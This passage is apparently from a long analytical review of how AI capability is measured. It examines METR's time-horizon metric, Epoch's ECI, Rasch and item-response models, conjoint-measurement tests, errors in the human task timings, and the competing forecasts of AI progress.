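Under this formula, each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the time by ten, and a person with one unit less ability takes ten times as long on every task. An adult who remembers the multiplication tables can instantly answer questions that a young child has to work out, and a doctoral student in mathematics may need an hour for a problem that would take the same adult weeks. Few people would conclude that the student has hundreds of times the adult's mathematical ability. Psychologists commonly model ability as a multiplier on completion time, and the gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers fits this model. If the formula is right, the logarithm of the horizon is the linear quantity, and the horizon's exponential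 growth mostly reflects how people's working time responds to difficulty. How steeply difficulty for AI systems rises with human time is a separate question that only task-level results can settle.

No pattern of successes and failures could show whether h or log h is the real measure of capability, because METR's formula depends on log h − log t, which is the logarithm of the ratio h/t. Lewis doesn't claim to have shown that the logarithm is the true scale. Hours might be the real quantity, and our intuitions about ability might be compressed in the same way as our sight and hearing, which respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and sound. There is a similar choice of scale in physics, where momentum is conventionally mass times velocity, but Luce and Narens (1983) point out that adding the logarithms represents products of this kind equally well.

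The choice also connects METR's measure to Epoch's. Ho and colleagues found that a linear fit on the ECI explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and Epoch AI says that five ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon when the index launched. A steady rise in the ECI and an exponential rise in hours are therefore the same progress measured on different scales, at most one of which can be linear in capability.

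### Where the ECI gets its intervals

In its FAQ, Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

The intervals come from the link, the logistic curve in the ECI's formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an improvement from 50% to 60% corresponds to 0.41 units of capability, and one from 89% to 99% corresponds to 2.5 units, about six times as much. The curve flattens near the top, so each of the last few percentage points corresponds to a larger increase in capability.

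A different curve would give different distances. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, under which the two ten-point improvements are equal. It fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), and the two did similarly in cross-validation, which tests a curve on results not used to fit it. From the scores alone, they had little reason to prefer either set of intervals.

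In practice, the choice of link changes the details more than the broad picture. Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank and found that the two had a correlation of about 0.97, so plots of progress look much alike either way. But this correlation only weakly supports the ECI's intervals, because ranks are a bad measure of distance. If a company released one large improvement as a hundred small updates, the rank of its best model would rise by a hundred places instead of one, even though the final model would be equally capable.

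Lewis is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. If newer benchmarks have differently shaped curves, a change in the tests can appear in the fit as a change in the models. He raises a related concern about suites that combine older and newer tests.

### The Rasch model and comparisons that do not depend on the tasks

The Rasch model removes one source of arbitrariness by giving every item the same slope:

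log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

When two AIs attempt the same task, the difference between their log-odds of success is (ability of A − difficulty) − (ability of B − difficulty). The difficulty cancels out, so the comparison comes out the same whichever tasks the testers use. Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician who devised the model, called this property specific objectivity. Likewise, a comparison of two tasks doesn't depend on which AIs attempt them.

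Because of specific objectivity, the Rasch model makes a simple prediction about the tasks that exactly one of two AIs, A and B, completes. The share completed by A depends only on the difference in ability between the two. If A's ability is higher by 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), A completes three-quarters of these tasks, whether they are easy or hard. Chess ratings follow almost the same formula, with an opponent in place of a task.

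A unit on a Rasch scale has a definite meaning because it always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. We could also define strength as e^ability, which turns the interval scale into a ratio scale on which double the strength means double the odds. Lewis accepts all of this but says the scale measures the wrong thing. A model that beats another at competitive programming 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but nobody would call it a thousand times better at writing software. The scale has real units of success at these tasks, but broader ability could be almost any increasing function of it.

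*Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to task-level results of AI agents from many benchmarks and compared the resulting ranking with the ECI's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 across 74 models, and the correlations for programming and mathematics separately were nearly the same. The comparison used only ranks because the two sets of benchmarks differ. It is therefore evidence that the two measures order models similarly, but it does not test whether the distances between models also agree.

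Real benchmarks rarely have equal slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two with the same difficulty, 145.4 ECI points. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

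A ten-point increase in ECI multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 140 but easier for one at 150. An ECI point therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds of success, and how far apart two models look depends on which benchmarks are used to test them. METR's formula has a similar problem because it gives each AI its own slope. If all AIs shared one slope, the formula would be a Rasch model in which ability is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon.

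Mokken scaling, by contrast, puts few constraints on the shape of the curves. It still assumes a single ability, but requires only that the chance of success on each item never falls as ability rises. A stricter version also requires that the order of difficulty of the items be the same for all test-takers. Many more sets of results meet these conditions than meet Rasch's, but the resulting scale is only ordinal. Lewis sees a choice between strong assumptions that give exact units of the wrong quantity and weak assumptions that give no units. He places the ECI between the two and thinks it has some of the faults of each.

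### Testing whether an interval scale is possible

Measurement theorists can test for interval structure without first choosing a link. The method came out of an old dispute about what counts as measurement. According to *Fundamental Measurement*, the physicist Norman Campbell held that measurement requires a physical process of addition. For example, we know that kilogram units are equal because two one-kilogram weights together balance a two-kilogram weight. Two minds can't be combined and compared this way. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* describes a British committee's report on measuring sensations, in which the committee's physicists concluded that psychology could have no measurement in any true sense.

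In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that quantities can be measured on an interval scale without being physically added. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two things jointly produce a third, as an AI's ability and a task's easiness produce a success rate. If the success rates can be rescaled, without changing their order, so that each equals ability plus easiness, and if the levels of both are numerous and finely graded enough, then ability and easiness each have an interval scale, with a common unit.

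The idea is to measure steps in ability against steps in easiness. If moving to an easier task helps more than moving to a better AI, the step in easiness is the larger one. Comparisons like this have to agree with one another. The following invented success rates look orderly:

| | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest AI | .10 | .40 | .50 |
| Middle AI | .35 | .45 | .75 |
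| Strongest AI | .60 | .70 | .90 |

All three AIs find the tasks hard in the same order, and all three tasks rank the AIs in the same order. Mokken's stricter conditions therefore hold, but no additive scale can fit the table:

1. The weakest AI on the medium task (.40) does better than the middle AI on the hard task (.35). The step in easiness from hard to medium must be larger than the step in ability from weakest to middle.
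2. The middle AI on the easy task (.75) does better than the strongest AI on the medium task (.70). The step from medium to easy must be larger than the step from middle to strongest.
3. Adding the two, the whole step from hard to easy must be larger than the whole step from weakest to strongest. The weakest AI on the easy task should then do better than the strongest AI on the hard task. But its success rate is .50, against .60.

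This check is called double cancellation because the middle AI and the medium task cancel out when we add the two comparisons. It uses only the order of the rates, so taking logarithms, log-odds or any other transformation that keeps the order would not remove the contradiction. The choice of link function therefore can't be its cause.

Passing the check proves much less. The nine cells of such a table can be ordered without ties in 42 ways that respect the order of its rows and columns, and 36 of these satisfy double cancellation. If every order were equally likely, six tables in seven would pass by chance. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, recommend checking every three-by-three block within a larger table, but stress that a table with no violations may still not be additive.

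Psychologists have applied the theory with some success. In *Binaural Additivity of Loudness*, Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972) tested whether the loudness of a sound heard through both ears is the sum of a contribution from each ear. They found that it is when both ears receive some sound, and the resulting scales agreed well with the usual ratio scales of loudness. An interval scale of AI capability would need this kind of result.

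### What sampling error does to the check

Nobody observes success rates directly. METR makes six runs of each task, so if an AI's true rate is 40%, the standard error of its measured rate is 20 percentage points. The contradiction in the example depends on gaps of five points, and a table that is perfectly additive could easily produce it by chance. The Rasch model can generate these rates:

| | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
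|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest AI | .14 | .29 | .53 |
| Middle AI | .30 | .51 | .74 |
| Strongest AI | .56 | .75 | .89 |

None differs from the earlier table by more than about 11 points. Testers would need roughly 750 runs in each cell to show, at two standard errors, that .40 is really higher than .35. Sampling error can also hide a real violation by reversing one of the comparisons it depends on.

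The original theory does not allow for chance, and Perline and colleagues think that is why psychologists rarely used it. They present the Rasch model as a version that does, because statisticians can test how well it fits. Their first example estimated the "ability" of 490 released prisoners to complete parole without a violation. It used nine yes-or-no items from their records, such as whether a person had finished school or had a history of opiate use. They ran a Rasch analysis, then had a computer search freely for the rising transformation that made the table most nearly additive. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at .997. For these data the logistic link was close to the one the free search chose, which answers part of Lewis's complaint that the link is only a convention.

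But a closer test found that the relative easiness of six of the nine items differed between people with low and high scores, which violates the Rasch model. The overall fit had looked good, if anything too good. Two scales can therefore correlate highly even when the property that would justify their intervals fails.

Perline and colleagues could not give a person the same item many times and expect independent answers, so they had to treat everyone with the same total score as equally able. But testers can run an AI on the same task as many times as their budget allows, starting fresh each time. Hundreds of runs per cell are impractical for tasks that take days but feasible for short ones, and a conjoint test of short tasks would at least show whether equal steps are possible at that end of the scale.

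### Michell's challenge to psychological measurement

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities without first testing whether they are. They fit a model that treats the attributes as quantities, then take the resulting numbers as measurements. For Michell, whether an attribute has the structure of a quantity is an empirical question, and the answer could be no. A person can have more or less of something without there being any fact about how much more. The textbook chapter *Measurement Theory* places Michell among several critics who doubt that standard practice can show psychological attributes to be quantitative, and who propose additive conjoint measurement as a stronger foundation.

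Followers of Rasch reply that data that fit his model have passed the test Michell asks for. *Fundamental Measurement for Psychology* claims that Rasch's work has already given psychology a new and sounder form of measurement. Michell answers that this form of measurement is paradoxical because it loses its units as it becomes more precise. Under the Rasch model, all the information about distances comes from chance. If greater precision removed the chance element, every taker would pass every item below their ability and fail every item above it, and only an order would remain.

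The paradox matters for AI because repeated runs of a task often agree, so an AI's results on any single task contain little information about distance. Most of the gradual slope in a fitted curve comes from differences between tasks of similar length, and so from METR's choice of tasks. A defender of the Rasch model could say that chance is part of what it describes, since an AI that completes a task in 90% of runs is more reliable than one that completes it in 60%. That is a fair answer for tasks with intermediate success rates, but it is less useful for the many tasks that a given AI always passes or always fails.

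Other psychologists reply that the numbers are useful in practice. IQ scores predict academic achievement and job performance reasonably well, whether or not the gap between 85 and 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 130 and 145. The chapter reports psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma's view that taking the critics seriously would require major changes in psychology. For AI, this practical defence covers rankings and forecasts that researchers can check against later results, but it doesn't cover a claim that progress has accelerated, because that claim compares the sizes of gaps between scores.

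Some comparisons of distances don't need a full interval scale because, as Lewis points out, people can often rank gaps they can't measure. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger. Similarly, someone might reasonably judge that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than the step between two recent updates. People could use such judgements to detect a very large acceleration, but not a change in doubling time from seven months to four.

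### Temperature as a precedent

The history of temperature gives some hope of doing better. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists built a numerical scale before they had a theory of what it measured. They had the same circular problem as Epoch. To check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, they needed a thermometer they already trusted. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at the fixed points but disagreed at temperatures in between.

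Temperature measurement improved in stages, each correcting the one before, without starting from certainty. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault checked only whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the new theory of heat engines to define a temperature that doesn't depend on any particular substance.

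Researchers could run a test like Regnault's on capability indexes by fitting the same index to separate collections of benchmarks and checking whether the gaps between models agree, as well as their order. Lewis also thinks AI systems are in principle better subjects than people, because they don't tire and testers can reset them. He suggests that scaling laws might one day play the part that heat engines played for Thomson.

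He doesn't expect this soon, and gives good reasons. Most liquids expand nearly evenly, so early thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas one measure of AI rises in a straight line and another rises exponentially. AI also has no fixed reference point like the freezing point of water, which is the same no matter who builds the thermometer. Epoch's two reference points are AI models, and benchmark makers choose tests that separate the models available at the time.

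### Bits and money as alternative units

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes measuring difficulty in bits, without using results from people or from the AI systems under test. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item's difficulty is the number of bits needed to specify the rule, given the sequence and what a reference language model already knows, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. This sum estimates the effort of finding the answer by systematic search, where zero bits means there is nothing left to find and each extra bit doubles the effort.

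Hernández-Orallo claims that this gives a ratio scale, on which testers can estimate an item's difficulty before any AI has solved it. Across twelve language models, success fell as estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' scores correlated with the ECI at 0.76. The number of bits still depends on the choice of reference model, and a search may not find the shortest rule. Ten more bits also multiply the search effort by about a thousand, and, as with hours and doublings, the theory of search doesn't determine whether capability is proportional to the bits or to the effort.

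Measuring AI progress in money avoids the question of what capability is. Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad summary, because they concern something people already care about. If customers pay more for an upgraded model, the difference shows what the upgrade is worth to them, whatever the size of the gain in capability. Time horizons seem only loosely related to economic value, even though employers pay for labour by the hour. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding a 20% slowdown with AI to finding a 20% gain, though the second result has many caveats.

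Economic figures also depend on much more than what AI can do. Companies may sell access below cost, customers need time to change how they work, and a model may be good enough to transform a job long before anyone builds the product that does so. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment remain hard to detect, so even two economic measures imply different rates of progress.

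Prices can't replace a capability scale entirely, either. To say that AI has become cheaper, an economist has to compare models of equal quality, which requires some measure of quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds such a price index for AI services, estimates one capability number per model from benchmark scores, using difficulties and slopes much as the ECI does. The capability scale's zero and unit are arbitrary and don't affect the price index. But stretching one part of the scale more than another could change how much of a price difference the index attributes to quality.

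## Task-by-task tests of human time as a measure of difficulty for AI

A time horizon can be informative even without an interval scale, as long as AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Results on individual tasks can test this. In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate across models and compared it with how long the task took people. The average fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time, and the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation between tasks.

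Much of that fit comes from very short tasks. Of the 170 tasks, 66 belong to a set METR calls SWAA, single steps that take people at most 30 seconds. Most of the rest belong to HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The first version of GPT-4 completed 98% of the SWAA tasks but only 23% of the HCAST tasks. When a reader of *How to game the METR plot* refitted the line without SWAA, the slope barely changed, but R² fell to 0.51.

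One of METR's researchers replied that a narrower range of lengths naturally lowers R². If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation in success, however much it mattered in general. METR built SWAA partly to widen the range. The reply is a good answer to the suspicion that the correlation is spurious. But capable models pass nearly all the SWAA tasks, so the lower R² better indicates how well human time predicts which tasks they fail.

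For each model and task, Kwa and colleagues also calculated how far the success rate was above or below the rate predicted from the task's length. These deviations had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, compared with about 0.7 for the raw success rates. A task that is unexpectedly hard for its length for one model therefore tends to be so for others. We would expect this if tasks had an underlying difficulty, common to all models, that human time measures imperfectly, though a correlation of 0.38 is low enough that models could also differ substantially in their strengths and weaknesses.

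### Messy tasks

METR's staff read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that models struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when every test of a guess was costly. Two contractors and a researcher then rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes on its own, a mistake is irreversible, or the situation is novel. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

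On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what task length predicted, and messiness explained about a quarter of the remaining variation. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so some of the apparent effect of length could be an effect of messiness.

In *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026), Nathan Witkin argues that METR should have made its results on the more realistic tasks the headline, since METR accepts that these tasks better represent engineers' work. METR's results partly address this objection, because models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them just as quickly. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half.

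However, even the messier half of the tasks is tidy by ordinary standards. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They also chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the penalty for messiness may differ for later models.

A small experiment shows that messiness can affect people and AI in opposite ways. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. With the original instructions, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without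 the report's name, it searched more broadly. This is only one task, but it is one of the few cases in which researchers changed how long a task takes people and measured the effect on an AI's success rate.

### Converting human time into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data to find out how latent difficulty changes with human time. They used 26 AIs and the 228 tasks of METR's enlarged suite, which fall into 79 families of similar tasks. One family, for example, consists of making crosswords of different sizes. Their starting point, or baseline, is a simplified version of METR's formula:

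log-odds of success = ability − slope × log₂(human time)

The baseline has a separate ability for each AI but one slope for all of them, whereas METR's published method fits a slope for each AI. The baseline still assumes that every doubling of human time, from one second to 30 hours, makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relax this assumption in two ways.

Their spline model replaces the logarithm with a flexible curve, f:

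log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂(human time))

A spline is a chain of short curves that join smoothly. Nguyen and Fithian's spline can be steep in some places and flat in others, but they don't let it fall, so longer tasks can't become easier on average. All the AIs share the same curve, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI in general.

The spline model still treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Their item response theory (IRT) model drops that assumption as well:

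log-odds of success = ability − slope × difficulty

difficulty = f(log₂(human time)) + family effect + task effect

The family effect allows all tasks of one kind, such as crosswords, to be harder than is typical for their length, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The sizes of both effects can vary with length. To predict an AI's success at tasks of a given length, the model averages over all the difficulties those tasks could have. The model is a kind of Rasch model because the AIs share one slope.

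Repeated runs of the same AI on the same task agree strongly, so the IRT model also includes a correlation between them. If that correlation were 0.5, for example, eight runs would contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Without this adjustment, a task an AI attempted many times would have too much influence on the result.

### How well the new curves predict

A more flexible curve will always fit the data it was built from at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks held back from the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. They kept each family within one group so that no model had the advantage of being fitted on near-copies of the test tasks.

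The evaluation used four scores. The log score and the Brier score compare the predicted probabilities with the actual successes and failures. The other two test how well a model places the 50% and 80% horizons. Applying each score with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12, and the baseline beat METR's published method on 11.

The 12 wins out of 12 are weaker evidence than 12 independent wins would be, because all the comparisons use the same tasks and runs. For most individual AIs, the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero, and the evidence comes mainly from pooling the AIs. The gains were largest for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly models from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest AIs, all three methods give nearly the same curve,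 so the reanalysis barely changes how well recent models appear to do.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a half-hour task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for AI than a two-minute one. The horizon can therefore rise a lot between these lengths with little improvement in ability.

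Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by one unit for each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only a fifth of a unit. An AI would then need 0.7 more units of ability to go from 3 minutes to 30, but 3.3 more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two jumps look equally large on METR's chart because each is 3.3 doublings of human time.

Nguyen and Fithian show the same thing with success rates. They estimated each AI's chance of success at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. At every length, the success rates of an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differed much less than those of AIs on either side of other jumps on the chart.

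Human time predicts difficulty for AI well across the whole suite but poorly among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. In terms of Nguyen and Fithian's checklist, the relation between human time and difficulty therefore varies with task length.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR measured human time well, but the flat stretch might reflect how METR timed its shorter tasks rather than how difficulty rises with human time. When METR's staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts, they found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore contain anything from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work. Random errors in the timings would also make the curve look flatter than it is.

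### Ability under another name

The IRT model gives each AI an ability score and a time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores to minutes, and the rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the IRT model's own time horizons did.

This happens because METR's method converts ability into minutes at a constant rate, ignoring the bend in the curve. Its estimate of an AI's ability depends on results across all tasks, so a flat stretch covering part of the range has little effect on it. METR's chart may therefore show ability more accurately than it shows time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that anyone who believes the true curve is bent should not call METR's estimate a time horizon, though it may still be a valuable measure of ability.

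This match means the flat stretch has barely distorted the shape of METR's chart. But the match is partly a result of the method, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the two constants of the rescaling to make the fit as close as possible, and both sets of numbers come from the same successes and failures. The match doesn't show that the "ability" is anything broader than success at METR's tasks.

### Whether horizons add anything to accuracy

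*How to game the METR plot*, written under the name shash42, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. Shash42 calculated horizons from only each model's overall accuracy on HCAST and the lengths of the tasks, assuming the same slope for every model. The horizons still followed the familiar exponential trend. The calculation ignored which tasks each model had passed, so a model could have failed the short tasks and passed the long ones and still have received the same horizon.

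When all AIs share a slope and attempt the same tasks, an AI's fitted horizon depends on its results only through its overall success rate. There are about 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours, so if tasks were spread evenly across them, each gain of roughly six percentage points in accuracy would double the horizon. The real figures are similar. One of shash42's readers noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 scored 70%, while the horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice as long.

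METR's method does use some information about which tasks an AI passed, because it gives each AI its own slope, but that information seems to help little. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curves and found that a single slope for all AIs predicted held-out task families best. Estimating a separate slope for each AI added more noise than useful information.

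A METR employee who replied to shash42 in a personal capacity largely agreed about where the exponential comes from. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. The trend also holds when other curves replace the logistic one. But the employee said that models consistently do worse on longer tasks, which makes it reasonable to summarise their performance with one horizon.

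The conversion is meaningful because of that consistency. If an AI's successes were unrelated to task length, the formula would still produce a number of minutes, but the number would describe nothing about the AI. When AIs share a slope, human times can't change their ranking by accuracy. Human times add a unit, and its usefulness depends on how well human time correlates with difficulty. That correlation is strong over the whole suite but weak in the flat stretch.

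### How much a few tasks can matter

Shash42 also argued that having only 14 tasks between one and four hours distorted individual models' horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all of the roughly six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the curve used to estimate its horizon. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its models on that skill for safety reasons. If so, the horizon partly reflected Anthropic's policy on cybersecurity.

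*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR's confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. In his January note, Kwa accepts that the small number of tasks had become a problem, and explains that METR put quality ahead of quantity because tasks and human timings are very expensive. He adds that errors tend to affect all models in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

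Barry's note uses Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, to show how sensitive the horizons at the top of the range had become.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (METR's method) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope for all AIs | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
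| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, surprisingly, a model that does better on short tasks gets a shorter horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fit much worse unless the curve flattens. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, so the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Turning those failures into successes makes the fitted curve steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter length.

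METR had already made a related mistake. Until 3 March 2026, its software included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Another concern is that a developer could have trained on the public tasks. Most of the gap of nearly five hours comes from four machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. He thinks the drop illustrates how much a handful of tasks can change the result. Most of his alternative estimates fall within METR's published intervals, which already account for the choice of tasks. He considers that choice the largest source of uncertainty.

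### Errors in the human times

METR had no usable human timing for 29% of the tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data and relied on an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are most common among the tasks that matter most for leading models. According to a statistician who works with METR, people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks.

Barry estimated the errors in METR's human times from tasks that had several timings, or both a timing and an estimate. About 80% of individual timings fell within a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to include many that METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. This lowered the horizon of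 Opus 4.6 by 36%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% reduction.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR counts only successful human attempts, and fewer than half of attempts on many of the longer tasks succeeded. The people who finished were probably faster than average. METR's payments also encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to tasks they could finish. Kwa and colleagues think they may therefore have underestimated the length of long tasks. ErnestScribbler tried to correct for this, which raised horizons by 28–47%. The two biases are of similar size and may partly cancel out, but nobody has estimated them together.

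METR's main defence is that its tasks span too wide a range of lengths for timing errors to change the doubling time much. This defence is weaker for narrower sets of tasks, as METR's own work shows. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source projects, using the benchmark's estimates of how long an engineer would need. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days the same method gave for METR's tasks over a similar period.

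The estimates were probably part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues used a typical time of 3.9 minutes for fixes that were supposed to take less than 15 minutes, but contractors they timed on four of these fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating how long easy tasks take makes early models' horizons too short, so later progress looks faster. Any claim that progress accelerated over a year or two also depends on a narrow range of task lengths, so it has the same weakness.

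### Trajectories that fit equally well

Moss used an IRT model much like Nguyen and Fithian's to ask whether METR's data can show that horizons grow exponentially. He assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, with random variation between tasks, and tried four curves for ability over time. If ability rises in a straight line, horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic curve makes horizons grow faster than exponentially, a power law can make them grow faster or slower than that, and a saturating curve eventually levels off.

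All four shapes fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. Moss uses the 125-year threshold because of its role in a forecast of automated coding.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
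| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted the models with all the available data, and the fits were still about equally good. Human time can therefore be a decent guide to difficulty even if it doesn't show whether progress is accelerating.

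METR had a more effective answer to Moss's claim that its 80% horizons were too long by an order of magnitude. The claim depends on what an 80% horizon means. It could be the length at which an AI completes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. Suppose half the tasks of the first length are easier, with a 95% success rate, and half are harder, with a 45% success rate. The AI then completes only 70% of them, so the second length must be shorter. Moss considered the second definition more useful and thought METR had used the first.

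The METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy, so its method is already closer to the definition Moss prefers. Moss conceded that METR had not used the other definition, but doubted that its method matched his own, because METR never explicitly averages over tasks of different difficulty. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, his method gave an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. The statistician who works with METR used Moss's definition in a separate statistical model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models. He suspects that Moss mistook errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. If he is right, much of the disagreement comes from how each analysis treats tasks that nobody has timed.

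Moss's forecasts also depend on the relation between human time and difficulty continuing beyond METR's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the relation to stay close to a straight line past 30 hours, and point out that checks on a straight-line model would not detect a new bend. At 2,000 working hours a year, a one-month horizon is about two and a half doublings past 30 hours, and a 125-year horizon is another ten or eleven doublings past that.

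## Time horizons compared across kinds of work

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, so the strong link in its suite between how long a task takes humans and how often AI systems succeed at it may not extend to other work. Other kinds of work could resemble software in three ways: longer tasks could be harder for AI systems, a given system could have the same time horizon, and horizons could grow at the same rate.

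To see which of these coherence requires, suppose that each AI has a single ability and that difficulty in any one domain depends on human time:

difficulty = a + b × log₂(human time)

An AI's 50% horizon is the length at which difficulty equals ability, so

log₂(horizon) = (ability − a) / b

The constants a and b may vary from one domain to another, with these results:

| How the domains differ | What happens to an AI's horizons |
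|---|---|
| Not at all | They are the same in every domain |
| In a only | They differ by a fixed factor and grow at the same rate |
| In b as well | They differ and grow at different rates |
| b is zero in one domain | The AI has no horizon in that domain |

A single ability is compatible with very different horizons and growth rates, as long as the AIs rank in the same order in every domain. Calling an AI "a two-hour model" without naming the kind of work also requires its horizons to match across domains. Similar growth rates are weak evidence either way. A child's height and vocabulary grow together without being one quantity, and developers can raise separate skills at the same pace by training models with more data and computing power.

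### Estimating horizons from published scores

The widest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, by Kwa and Cheng, from July 2025. They chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many AIs and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new experiments. They used METR's usual curve with an allowance for guessing, since random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

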